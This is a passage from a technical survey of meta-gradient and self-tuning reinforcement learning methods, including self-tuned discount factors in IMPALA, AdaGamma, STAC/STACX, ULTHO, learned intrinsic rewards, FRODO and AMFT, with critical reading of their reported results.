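For the large test, Xu and colleagues added self-tuning to IMPALA and trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. They used one γ and one λ for all states because state-dependent values had brought no significant benefit in preliminary experiments. They chose the outer loop's settings using six of the games and kept them the same for all 57.

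They scored the finished agents under two protocols. With human starts, each episode begins from a position sampled from human play, which the agent may not have reached by itself. With no-op starts, each episode begins with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, as in training. The table gives median human-normalised scores. The column headings are values of γ in rows where γ is fixed, and values of γ′ in rows where γ is tuned.

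| Tuned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Tuning γ raised the median in every column. Tuning λ alone raised it slightly with human starts and lowered it slightly with no-op starts. Compared with tuning γ alone, tuning both gave a higher median at γ′ = 0.995 and a lower one at 0.99. Xu and colleagues give these medians without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. There was also little room to improve on the baseline's λ = 1, since adjusting λ by hand had made no significant difference.

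The original IMPALA agent used γ = 0.99, and a better fixed value closes much of the gap in score between that agent and the best self-tuned one. Xu and colleagues tried four fixed values. With human starts, the median score was 144.4% at 0.99, 211.9% at 0.995, 208.5% at 0.998 and 114.9% at 0.999. With no-op starts, 0.995 was also the best. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 percentage points with human starts, and self-tuning γ and λ added another 81. With no-op starts, the same change added 65.3 points and self-tuning added only another 30.5.

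A comparison across columns gives firmer evidence that self-tuning does more than find a better constant. Even when the outer loss used the inferior discount factor, γ′ = 0.99, agents that tuned γ reached 233.2% and 280.9%. The best of four hand-set values reached 211.9% and 257.1% under the same protocols.

It is unclear why self-tuning outperformed the best fixed γ in this search. That γ was the same for all 57 games, while self-tuning learns a separate γ for each game and can change it during the run. Some of the gain may come from fitting γ to the game, which a separate search for each game could also do. Xu and colleagues do not report such a search, so their results do not show how much of the gain depended on changing γ over time. Self-tuning also did not eliminate the manual search, since they used the four-value comparison to find a good γ′.

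Xu and colleagues describe their result as a new state of the art for training on 200 million frames. Rainbow, the earlier agent they compare it with, had medians of 153% and 223% with the same number of frames. Rainbow also had a shallower network, so its comparison with IMPALA is weaker evidence about self-tuning than the comparisons within the table.

### Telling the agent its current settings

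Changing γ makes the critic's predictions inaccurate. If every step gives a reward of 1 forever, the correct value of each state is 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.995, a critic that was exactly right now predicts half the correct value. Observed returns then exceed its predictions whatever the agent does, so the policy term reinforces good and bad actions alike until the critic adjusts. Errors in the critic can also bias the meta-gradient. The policy has a similar problem, because it was trained to maximise the return under the old γ.

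Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the current η to both the policy and the critic as an extra input. A learned matrix turns η into a vector of 16 numbers, which the network receives together with its description of the state. The network can then learn how values depend on γ and adjust its predictions as soon as γ changes. The function is somewhat harder to learn because it covers a range of discount factors.

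Tuning γ improved the median score only when the agent received the extra input. With γ tuned and γ′ = 0.995, the median was 267.9% with the input and 183% without it. An agent that did not tune γ scored 211.9%. The input also lets a change in γ alter the agent's behaviour before any further update to its weights.

### AdaGamma: learning a discount factor without a meta-gradient

An agent can also learn its discount factor without differentiating through its own updates. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate network that outputs a discount factor γ(S) for each state, usually between 0.9 and 0.999. The actor-critic agent builds its value targets with γ(S) instead of a constant γ.

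The obvious way to train this network is to reduce the critic's one-step error, Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Sₜ)v(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ). But γ(S) is part of the target, so the network can shrink the error by making the target depend less on later estimates, without learning anything about the environment. AdaGamma instead minimises a return-consistency loss:

(Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Sₜ)v(Sₜ₊₁) − G)²

Here G is a return over several steps, typically five, computed with a separate reference discount factor. The algorithm treats G and v as constants, so the network can reduce the loss only by bringing the one-step target closer to G. With a reward of 1 and an estimated next-state value of 10, the best γ(S) is 0.96 if G is 10.6 and 0.92 if G is 10.2. If the critic's estimates were exactly right for the reference discount factor, that factor would be the best choice in every state, so differences between states come from errors in those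 estimates.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that training γ(S) on the one-step error fails. It drove γ(S) to nearly the same value, about 0.911, in every state. With return consistency, the average was 0.971 and the spread across states was about 15 times as large. They also tried updating the critic on half of a batch and training γ(S) on the one-step error in the other half, but γ(S) fell to its minimum of 0.9 on all three main tasks. Like a meta-gradient, this version uses held-out data, but it measures the held-out error with the learned discount factor itself. Xu and colleagues' outer loss uses a fixed γ′, so it can't be reduced by lowering the discount factor used to measure it, and this failure is not evidence against their method. Wang and colleagues do not compare AdaGamma with a meta-gradient.

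The two methods also differ in how they constrain the discount factor. The meta-gradient method always evaluates the updated agent with the same γ′. In AdaGamma's main experiments with SAC, an actor-critic algorithm, the reference starts at 0.98 and shifts every five episodes a tenth of the way towards the average discount factor the network currently produces. The network therefore learns from a reference that depends on its own output, and only a weak penalty ties the network to a fixed target. On a navigation task that measures reward and safety costs separately, the average discount factor reached 0.9989 in runs of a million steps, almost the permitted maximum. With the reference held fixed, it was 0.971 in runs of 300,000 steps. By the usual rule of thumb, these values correspond to horizons of about 900 and 34 steps.

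On this safety benchmark, SAC with AdaGamma earned about the same reward as SAC with a fixed γ of 0.99 (28.3 against 27.8). Its average cost was much lower (29.4 against 52.5) but still above the limit of 25. The improvement disappeared when Wang and colleagues computed G over ten steps instead of five, which gave a cost of 56.2, slightly worse than with the fixed γ. Costs varied widely between runs in all these conditions.

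On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, AdaGamma raised the score from 5,371 to 6,908. As on Atari, a better constant explains part of the gain, since SAC with γ fixed at 0.98 reached 6,346. Wang and colleagues also fixed γ at the average value AdaGamma had learned for each task, a check that the Atari test lacked. This gave 5,830 on Humanoid, and it also did worse than AdaGamma on the other two main tasks. The benefit therefore depends on variation in γ, across states or over the run, and not just on its average.

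Wang and colleagues then used AdaGamma in a live system at the Chinese delivery company JD Logistics, where the agent chose which discount coupons to offer. For four weeks they split about a million users evenly between SAC with AdaGamma and standard SAC. Both agents were rewarded for growth in a user's orders and penalized for unusually deep discounts. Orders per user increased more with AdaGamma throughout the test, a difference Wang and colleagues report as statistically significant. The overall subsidy rate was almost the same in both groups. The test had no group with a better constant γ, so it cannot show how much of the increase required a varying discount factor.

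## Self-tuning actor-critic agents: tuning every differentiable setting of the loss

The discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter λ are only two of the settings in an actor-critic loss. In *Self-Tuning Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later published as *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) used the outer loop to tune every setting that has a usable derivative. They built two agents on IMPALA. STAC (Self-Tuning Actor-Critic) tunes six settings. STACX adds two auxiliary copies of the policy and critic, each with six settings of its own. On Atari, the median score rose from 243% without tuning to 292% with STAC and 364% with STACX.

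### Six settings and a fixed outer loss

STAC's inner loss has the three terms of the A2C loss, each with an adjustable weight:

L(θ; η) = −gₚρ(G − v(S)) log π(A|S) + gᵥ(G − v(S))² − gₑH(π(·|S))

Here gₚ, gᵥ and gₑ are the weights on the policy, value and entropy terms. The factor ρ corrects for experience that an older version of the policy collected, and the coefficient α controls how this correction works. The return G depends on γ, λ and α. The meta-parameters are γ, λ, gₚ, gᵥ, gₑ and α.

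The outer loop can now change both γ and the balance between the entropy and policy weights, and both affect which policy is best. The coefficient α affects which policy's value the critic learns.

The outer loss has the same three terms, but with fixed settings. On Atari these are γ′ = 0.995, λ′ = 1, α′ = 1, and weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.01 on the policy, value and entropy terms. Xu and colleagues used only a policy term in their outer loss. Because STAC adds the value and entropy terms, its outer loop also favours settings that improve the critic's predictions or keep the policy random.

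A fourth term, with weight 1, penalises abrupt changes of policy. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the updated policy and the old one, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

KL = Σₐ π_new(a|S) log[π_new(a|S)/π_old(a|S)]

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. If the update shifts the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.02. If it shifts them to 90% and 10%, the penalty is 0.37, so the shift is four times as large but the penalty is about 18 times as large. Smaller loss weights produce smaller updates, so this term also tends to push the loss weights down. Zahavy and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.3, 1 and 2 on the KL term and found only modest differences, though 1 was apparently the best.

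All six settings start from a sigmoid value of 0.99, which puts λ, α and the loss weights at 99% of their outer values. The discount factor also starts at 0.99, but the outer loss uses γ′ = 0.995, so the agent begins with half the horizon of the outer loss.

### One training step

Each step of training updates the network and then the settings:

1. The copies of the agent that play the game send a batch of experience to the learner. On Atari, a batch holds 32 trajectories of 20 steps.
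2. The learner computes the current settings from η with the sigmoid function.
3. The learner computes the gradient of the inner loss with respect to θ. RMSProp, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, turns it into new weights θ′, which still depend on η.
4. The learner computes the outer loss at θ′ with the fixed settings, adds the KL penalty, and differentiates the sum with respect to η, back through the RMSProp update.
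5. The optimiser Adam moves η with a step size of 0.001. The next batch uses the new settings.

The fourth step uses the same batch as the third. Zahavy and colleagues describe self-tuning as a form of online cross-validation, but their pseudocode tests the updated agent on the experience it has just learned from. Xu and colleagues had used a separate batch to avoid favouring settings that fit chance events. A batch of 640 game steps averages out some of this noise, but the experiments include no version with separate batches, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown.

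### Importance weights and leaky V-trace

V-trace and its leaky version correct for experience collected by an older policy. Suppose that older policy, π₀, moves left half the time, while the current policy, π, moves left 80% of the time. A left move gives a reward of 1 and a right move gives 0. The average reward in the data is 0.5, but the current policy would average 0.8.

An action's importance weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, w = π(A|S)/π₀(A|S). A left move has weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a right move 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average reward is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 = 0.8, which matches the average reward under π. But the weights multiply over several steps. A run of 20 left moves has a combined weight of 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, so a few rare trajectories can dominate the estimate.

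V-trace therefore caps each weight, here at 1. Its target for the critic starts from the current estimate and adds a series of weighted one-step errors:

Gₜ = v(Sₜ) + δₜ + γkₜδₜ₊₁ + γ²kₜkₜ₊₁δₜ₊₂ + …

δₜ = ρₜ[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ)]

with ρₜ = min(1, wₜ) and kₜ = λ min(1, wₜ). If all the importance weights are 1, this is the ordinary λ-return. The factor ρₜ scales each error and determines which values the critic converges to. The factors kₜ set how strongly later errors influence earlier states, and so affect the speed of learning and the amount of noise.

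The cap biases the critic, which now learns the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(π₀, π) instead of the value of the current policy. In the example these minima are 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right, so the critic evaluates a policy that moves left 71% of the time, between the old policy's 50% and the current policy's 80%.

Leaky V-trace lets part of the excess weight through:

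ρₜ = α min(1, wₜ) + (1−α)wₜ

and kₜ is λ times the same mixture. At α = 1 this is V-trace, and at α = 0 it is the uncapped importance weight. At α = 0.5, the weight of a left move is 1.3 instead of 1, and the critic evaluates a policy that moves left 76% of the time. Lowering α therefore brings the critic closer to the current policy at the price of more noise. The derivative of ρₜ with respect to α is min(1, wₜ) − wₜ, which is −0.6 for a left move and 0 for a right move. The outer loop thus learns about α only from actions that have become more likely since the agent took them.

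### What the contraction theorem guarantees

Zahavy and colleagues prove that leaky V-trace gives the critic a definite answer to converge to. Their theorem concerns an operation that replaces the value of every state with its average target. The operation is a contraction, which means that it always brings two different sets of values closer together. It multiplies the largest difference between them by at most

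1 − (1−γ)(αβ + 1 − α)

where β is a positive lower bound on the average capped weight under the older policy. In the example that average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. At γ = 0.995, the bound is 0.9965 for V-trace and 0.995 for uncapped weights, so the guaranteed progress per application is small in both cases, though slightly greater at α = 0. Repeating the operation from any starting values leads to the same result, the exact value function of the mixed policy that moves left 71%, 76% or 80% of the time, depending on α.

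The proof assumes fixed policies, fixed settings and exact averages. During training, the agent uses a neural network and finite batches, and γ, λ and α change at every update. The theorem therefore shows that leaky V-trace is a sound target at any fixed setting, but does not guarantee that a self-tuning agent converges or that the outer loop finds a good α.

The theorem also requires that the coefficient in ρₜ be at least as large as the coefficient in kₜ, which is automatic when both use one α. In a variant of STACX, the outer loop tuned the two coefficients separately without enforcing this requirement. Across games, seeds and training, the requirement held 91.2% of the time, and 99.2% of the time it held to within 1%. Zahavy and colleagues interpret this as the meta-gradient discovering the rule. The variant scored 353%, slightly below the 364% scored with one α.

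### Auxiliary heads that serve the main one

STACX has three heads, each with its own policy and critic, on top of shared layers that process the screen. Only the main head chooses actions. The two auxiliary heads learn from the main head's experience, and leaky V-trace corrects for the difference between their policies and the main head's. Each head has its own γ, λ, α and loss weights, so STACX tunes 18 numbers.

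The outer loss covers only the main head, so it doesn't measure how well an auxiliary head would play. An auxiliary head's settings can affect the outer loss only by changing how the shared layers are updated, because the main head's own weights do not depend on those settings. If shortening an auxiliary task's horizon by lowering its γ would update the shared layers in a way that helps the main head, the meta-gradient lowers that γ. If the auxiliary task interferes with the main head, the outer loop can reduce the task's loss weights almost to zero.

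Zahavy and colleagues also tried two, five and eight heads in total. All of these did better on Atari than a single head and slightly worse than three. Performance also fell slightly when a randomly chosen head acted or when the agent acted on the average of the heads.

STACX's auxiliary tasks differ from the main task only in their settings. An outer loop can also choose what the agent predicts. In *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026), the meta-parameters are the weights of a "question network" that defines extra predictions for a trading agent to learn. The inner loop trains the agent on its main task and these predictions for several updates. The outer loop then changes the questions according to how the agent performs on the main task.

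### What each group of settings added on Atari

For their Atari test, Zahavy and colleagues trained agents on 57 games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. They averaged the human-normalised scores over the seeds and took the median across games. To see which settings mattered, they repeated the test with only some of the settings tuned and the rest fixed at their outer values:

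| Tuned settings | One head | Three heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243% | 247% |
| γ | 240% | 262% |
| γ and λ | 248% | 249% |
| γ, λ and the loss weights | 257% | 341% |
| All six | 292% (STAC) | 364% (STACX) |

The published abstract of Zahavy and colleagues credits STAC with raising the median from 243% to 364%, but the body of the paper uses that name only for the agent with one head. That agent raised the median by 49 points. The other 72 points came from adding two heads and tuning their settings as well.

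Performance clearly tended to improve as more settings were tuned, though less consistently than the paper describes. Tuning γ made almost no difference with one head, and adding λ with three heads reduced the median from 262% to 249%. Tuning the loss weights added 9 points with one head and 92 with three, probably because in STACX the weights also control how strongly each auxiliary task influences the shared layers.

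Adding two untuned auxiliary heads raised the median by only 4 points. This is a weak comparison because, with every setting fixed at its outer value, the auxiliary heads have the same loss as the main head and so learn the same task. The ablations include no agent whose heads had different but constant settings, so they do not show how much of STACX's gain required tuning during the run and how much came from having varied tasks.

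A conference reviewer of Zahavy and colleagues' paper objected to this mixture of two ideas and asked for a separate study of the auxiliary tasks. The reviewer also thought three seeds were too few to support conclusions, and called the learning curves' shaded bands of half a standard deviation misleading because readers could mistake them for confidence intervals. The researchers replied that three seeds on each of 57 games is a compromise the field has accepted. With that many games, a difference of 121 points is hard to attribute to chance, but the exceptions in the table are small enough to be noise.

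### The earlier agent with two tuned settings

STAC scored 248% when it tuned only γ and λ, well below the 287.6% that Xu and colleagues had reported for the same two settings. Their agent came close to the full STAC, which tuned six settings. The main difference was that only Xu and colleagues' network received the current settings as an extra input.

Zahavy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the input to their own code. With γ and λ tuned, the median rose to 280.6%, close to the earlier result. On a single head, giving the network its settings as input helped nearly as much as tuning four more settings. For STACX with all settings tuned, the same input lowered the median from 364% to about 307%, and they did not find out why.

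Like Xu and colleagues, they found no benefit from tuning γ alone without the extra input. But the median fell only from 243% to 240% in the new code, whereas Xu and colleagues had seen a large drop.

A later DeepMind team rebuilt STACX as a baseline for a bootstrapped version with a different outer loss, and the rebuilt agent reached a median of about 350%. It also learned from stored past experience and processed full-colour screens. Four of the original researchers were on this team, so this was not an independent replication, and no outside group appears to have published one on all 57 games.

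### Simulated robots

The second set of experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent must balance or move. Scores run from 0 to 1,000. The agents trained for 30 million steps under three conditions. In the first, they received direct measurements of the body, such as joint positions. In the second, they received camera images. The third was the Real-World Reinforcement Learning Challenge, which adds difficulties such as delays, noise and failed sensors.

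The abstract gives these average scores:

| Condition | IMPALA | With self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurements | 217 | 389 |
| Camera images | 108 | 202 |
| Real-world challenge | 195 | 295 |

Self-tuning helped in all three conditions, with and without auxiliary heads. The auxiliary heads helped agents that used camera images, but agents that used direct measurements did better without them. On direct measurements, STACX still beat IMPALA but did worse than STAC. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that an agent with direct measurements needs less help processing its input, and that STACX needs time to reduce the auxiliary loss weights. The reviewer who had criticised the number of seeds pointed out that they offered no evidence for this explanation.

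In the real-world challenge, STAC scored almost perfectly on the easy versions of two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a four-legged robot. Its average score was also higher than that of two strong existing algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. None of the agents solved the hardest tasks in the suite, such as controlling a humanoid. Actor-critic agents of this type were not the strongest available for such tasks, so the experiments are better evidence of how much self-tuning helps than of the best achievable score.

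### Sensitivity to the remaining settings

Self-tuning would save little work if its results depended heavily on the outer loss's settings, because engineers would have to tune those instead. Zahavy and colleagues therefore compared STACX with IMPALA on five randomly selected games. They tried five discount factors from 0.99 to 0.999, varying γ′ in STACX and γ in IMPALA. STACX had the higher average score in 18 of the 25 combinations of game and value (72%). With five values of the critic's weight, from 0.25 to 1, it scored higher in 20 of 25 (80%).

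These percentages mainly show that STACX's advantage held across different settings. An agent could score higher in most such comparisons and still be as sensitive to its settings as the other agent. James Bond and Chopper Command provide more direct evidence that STACX was less sensitive, because both agents did worse at low values of the discount factor or the critic's weight, but STACX's performance dropped less.

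Varying the starting values of the tuned settings between 0.99 and 0.999 had little effect on scores. All these values keep the inner loss close to the outer loss, so the test does not show whether STACX could recover from a bad start, such as γ = 0.5.

### How the settings moved

The paper plots the settings over an arbitrarily chosen run on James Bond and includes plots for the other games. The main head's discount factor γ converged to 0.995, the value used in the outer loss. The auxiliary heads' discount factors changed much more during training and were often lower. The auxiliary heads' settings tended to be more similar to each other than to the main head's. Zahavy and colleagues offer this as a reason why using five or eight heads brought no further gain.

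The coefficient α stayed close to 1 early in training, so the correction was almost ordinary V-trace. Towards the end, α fell consistently across games, which moved the correction towards uncapped importance weights. This is possibly because the step size for θ falls steadily to zero over an Atari run. The policy then changes less between collecting experience and learning from it, so removing the cap adds less noise.

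The loss weights rose and fell in patterns that Zahavy and colleagues say nobody could have designed by hand. They caution that the plots show only that the settings change, not that the changes help. The evidence for a benefit is indirect, since it consists of agents that tune their settings scoring higher while those settings change. The STAC and STACX experiments don't include a stronger test, which would be to train a new agent with each setting fixed at its average from a self-tuned run. Wang and colleagues later ran this test for the discount factor in AdaGamma.

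The main head's return to γ′ is also relevant to whether self-tuning changes what an agent pursues. In these runs, the discount factor for the acting policy ended at the value the researchers had chosen, and only heads that never acted showed lasting departures from that value.

### The cost, and what engineers must still choose

The extra running time depended on the hardware. On TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, an Atari run took 70 minutes with IMPALA and 71 with STAC. With auxiliary heads, it took 83 minutes without self-tuning and 84 with it. When the learner ran on a graphics processor, IMPALA took 105 minutes, while STAC took 129 and STACX 133, roughly 25% longer. Zahavy and colleagues explain that the learner often waits for data on TPUs, so it can do the extra calculations while it would otherwise be idle. The small difference in minutes on TPUs therefore understates the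 extra computation.

Engineers still choose the outer loss, the starting values, the outer optimiser's settings, and everything outside the loss, such as the network and the batch size. For the control tasks, the researchers had to choose a new step size and discount factor. They argue that self-tuning adds no manual work compared with IMPALA, because the settings it adds can keep their default values.

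Much of that convenience depends on earlier tuning. One reviewer of Zahavy and colleagues' paper noted that the sigmoid only lets the outer loop scale down loss weights that other researchers had already tuned well. This prevents the agent from choosing harmfully large weights, but it also limits what self-tuning can discover. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, called the work mostly incremental but found it convincing evidence that an agent can tune its settings on a wide range of tasks.

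### ULTHO: tuning without gradients

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ULTHO* that meta-gradient methods are limited in use because they need the learning algorithm's gradients and add computation. ULTHO also tunes settings during a single run, but it treats the learning algorithm as a black box. It frames the choice of settings as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far.

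Engineers first list a few values for each setting, for example 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the value weight. Before each update, ULTHO picks one setting to vary and then one of its values. Both choices use the same rule, which takes the option with the highest

Q + C√(log t / N)

where Q is the option's average payoff over a recent window, N is how often ULTHO has chosen it, t is the number of rounds so far, and C controls exploration. Suppose that C = 1 and t = 100. An option with Q = 5 and N = 80 has a total of 5.24. Another with Q = 4.5 and N = 4 has a total of 5.57, so ULTHO tries the second option despite its lower average.

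Yuan and colleagues tested ULTHO with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, ULTHO improved training performance in 15 games. When the levels included unfamiliar ones, it raised the average normalised score from 40.4% to 56.0%. The best competing method, which trains a population of agents, reached 51.2% with four times as many environment steps. ULTHO also beat ordinary PPO on all five Atari games tested, but not on a set of small mazes with rare rewards.

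None of the competing methods used meta-gradients, so these results do not show which approach works better. The objection about added computation is correct, but an increase of about 25% is small compared with training several agents. The need for gradients is a greater obstacle when engineers cannot rewrite the learning algorithm. ULTHO can also tune whole-number settings that have no derivative, such as the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. But it can choose only from the listed values, whereas a meta-gradient can adjust a setting continuously.

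ULTHO did not tune the discount factor γ, and its payoff would have to be modified to do so. The payoff is the critic's average estimate of the return after an update. If rewards are positive, a higher γ raises this estimate even when the agent's behaviour stays the same, so the bandit would tend to choose high values of γ regardless of their effect on performance. STAC avoids this problem because its outer loss computes returns with a fixed γ′.

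## Tuning other parts of the objective: added rewards, learned targets and mixing weights

STAC tunes a few numbers in a hand-designed loss. The same chain rule works for any part of the loss that has a useful derivative, even a neural network with many thousands of weights. Researchers have used it to learn an extra reward, to replace the return with a network's output, and to set the balance between competing aims. As the outer loop controls more of the inner loss, the result depends more on what stays fixed outside that loss.

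### A learned reward on top of the game's reward

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the agent a second source of reward. They call the reward that defines the task, such as the change in a game's score, the extrinsic reward. A separate network with weights η takes the state and the action and outputs an intrinsic reward between −1 and 1. At each step, the policy trains on

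R + w r_η(S, A)

where R is the extrinsic reward, r_η the intrinsic reward and w a fixed weight. The outer loop changes η so that the updated policy earns more extrinsic reward.

An agent with limited data or a limited network may collect more of the designer's reward if it trains on a different reward, just as it may if it trains with a low discount factor. Some added rewards never change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(S) to the reward when the agent moves from state S to state S′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode these additions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state. Zheng and colleagues do not restrict their reward network in this way, so it can change which policy is best.

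With a plain policy-gradient update for the action at time t, the derivative of the new weights is

dθ′/dη = αw Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ [∂r_η(Sᵢ, Aᵢ)/∂η] ∂log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)/∂θ

where the sum runs over all steps i from t onwards. An intrinsic reward at step i therefore reinforces the action at that step and, with discounting, all the actions before it. The outer loop multiplies this derivative by the gradient of the extrinsic return. If making those actions more likely would raise the game score, the network learns to pay more at step i.

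Properly measuring the updated policy's extrinsic return would take a second episode. To save data, the algorithm reuses the first episode and corrects for the policy change with importance weights. Xu and colleagues objected to this reuse.

On 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, A2C scored higher with the learned reward than without it in every game, and by more than 10% in nine. In 13 of the 15, it also beat a version of A2C that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two settings with the learned reward and reported the best, but they kept plain A2C at its default settings. The best of 24 noisy results tends to beat a single baseline even if the learned reward does nothing, so the smaller gains are weak evidence that it helps.

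Their experiments on simulated robots used the same settings for every robot. To make the task harder, they delivered the extrinsic reward as a sum every 20 steps. Over ten runs each, the learned reward improved the performance of PPO on four of five robots and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. The network can give a reward at every step, which may explain why it helps when the extrinsic reward is delayed.

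In these robot experiments, w was 1 and the extrinsic reward was multiplied by 0.01, so the learned reward could make up much of what the policy trained on. Zheng and colleagues then removed the extrinsic reward from the inner loss, so the policy trained only on the learned reward and the extrinsic reward could influence it only through η. This worked about as well as the mixture on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. Updates to η could now change the entire reward in the inner loss, while the extrinsic reward in the outer loss and the discount factor stayed fixed.

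### Judging a reward by the policy it eventually produces

The outer loop in these experiments looks only one policy update ahead. An alternative is to evaluate a reward by the behaviour of an agent that has finished training on it. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem:

minimise f(x, π*(x)) over x, where π*(x) is the policy with the highest return under reward x

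Here x stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward, and f is the designer's own objective, which stays fixed along with the rules of the environment.

The two standards can lead to different added rewards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 2, which is worth about 1.81 after discounting at γ = 0.99. Early in training, the agent reaches the late reward only 40% of the time when it waits, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 1.81, or about 0.72, and taking the early reward is better. An outer loop that evaluates the agent after one update would therefore raise the added reward for taking it. A bi-level method would evaluate the fully trained agent, which always reaches the late reward, and would reject any bonus above 0.81 because it would make that agent stop waiting.

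The bi-level standard has the opposite weakness: it assigns no value to a reward that only speeds up learning, because two rewards with the same best policy lead to the same final behaviour. Potential-based shaping would have no value by this standard, although it can greatly reduce the experience a real agent needs.

A bi-level gradient is also harder to compute. The exact formula contains the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to the policy, and estimating that matrix from samples takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues avoid the matrix by adding a penalty for falling short of the best return available under the current reward, which requires only first derivatives. Because several policies may be equally good, they add an entropy bonus that makes the best one unique, and they shrink the bonus to zero during training. In the limit, this selects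 the most random of the best policies. They update the reward and the policy in a single loop, but change the reward more slowly so that the policy has time to adapt.

For environments with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm provably converges to a point where the gradient of the designer's objective is zero, though this need not give the best reward. The guaranteed rate is slow because the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted squared size of the gradient, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024. If the entropy bonus stays constant, the exponent is 3 and the factor is 8, but the algorithm then solves a slightly different problem. The algorithm reached better solutions than the comparison methods in both experiments, which were small. One used a grid world in which the outer level chose the position of the goal, and the other trained a small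 language model to write happy tweets.

### FRODO: a network that outputs the training target

An added reward still enters a return that people defined. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* introduced FRODO (Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online), an algorithm that replaces the return G in the inner actor-critic loss with the output of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements.

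For each step of a trajectory, the network receives the reward, the discount factor and the critic's estimate for the next state. On Atari, it also receives the probability of the chosen action under the current policy and under the older policy that collected the data. It processes the trajectory backwards, so its target for step t can depend on everything that followed. The λ-return can be computed recursively in the same direction from the first three inputs, and V-trace needs only the two probabilities in addition. The network could therefore learn to reproduce either of them, or compute something quite different.

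The outer loss is an ordinary actor-critic loss with a hand-written return. The agent makes five updates with the network held fixed. The outer loop then tests the updated agent on a new trajectory and differentiates through all five updates. The weights on the value and entropy terms stay fixed in both loops.

On Atari, the outer loss has a second term that keeps the targets consistent with one another by penalising the squared difference between Gₜ and Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. If this difference were zero at every step, each target would be the discounted sum of the real rewards up to the end of the trajectory plus a discounted final value, and the network could choose only that final value. With a weight of 0.1 on the penalty, learning was much faster and more stable than without it, and final scores were higher. A weight of 1 hurt performance, perhaps because it constrained the targets too much.

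Two toy problems tested whether FRODO could learn techniques that people usually build in. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a small grid to catch a falling pellet, and the only reward, 1 or −1, comes at the end. Each inner update received just three consecutive steps, so the network could train the agent to play perfectly only by bootstrapping, which means using the critic's estimates in place of later rewards. FRODO learned to do this, and over ten runs the agent reached the maximum average score of 1, more than any agent that looks only three steps ahead could achieve.

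In the other problem, a critic predicted the outcome of a random walk along five states, and the reward at the left end switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. FRODO predicted more accurately than a λ-return critic at any of six values of λ, and recovered faster after each switch. Part of this advantage may have come from a larger effective step size. A target twice as far from the current estimate moves the estimate twice as far, and the λ-return critics all used one fixed step size.

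The large test covered all 57 Atari games at 16 billion frames each, 80 times as many as Xu and colleagues had used to tune γ and λ. FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but overtook it and finished with a clearly higher median score. It starts slowly because it discovers its objective within a single lifetime, so each new agent begins with an untrained network, whereas a rule learned over many lifetimes is ready to use.

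A network that outputs the whole loss, which earlier multi-lifetime methods had used, performed badly on all eight of the games where it was compared with one that outputs a target. This is probably because an arbitrary loss can push the agent's estimates away without limit, while a target always pulls them towards some value. A self-tuning agent has only one lifetime, so it can't recover from such a failure in the next one as a multi-lifetime method can.

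In the same runs, the gap between the learned target and the V-trace return in the outer loss changed during training and differed greatly between games. The target stayed close to V-trace throughout only in Pong. A large gap does not prove that the agent was learning to pursue a different goal. Adding 10 to every target, for instance, would produce a large gap, but the critic would soon learn to predict the extra 10 and the advantages would return to normal.

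### Balancing imitation against reward in a language model

Tuning a single number can also change an objective substantially if that number sets the balance between two different aims. In *AMFT*, published in August 2025, the policy is a language model and an episode is one written solution to a problem. The inner loss is

L = (1 − m)L_RL + mL_SFT

L_RL is a reinforcement-learning loss whose reward depends on the final answer. L_SFT is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to imitate example solutions. Training uses only L_SFT at m = 1 and only L_RL at m = 0.

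The outer loop adjusts m to raise U, the average reward on held-out problems. Its one-step formula is

dU/dm ≈ −α ∇U(θ′) · [∇L_SFT(θ) − ∇L_RL(θ)]

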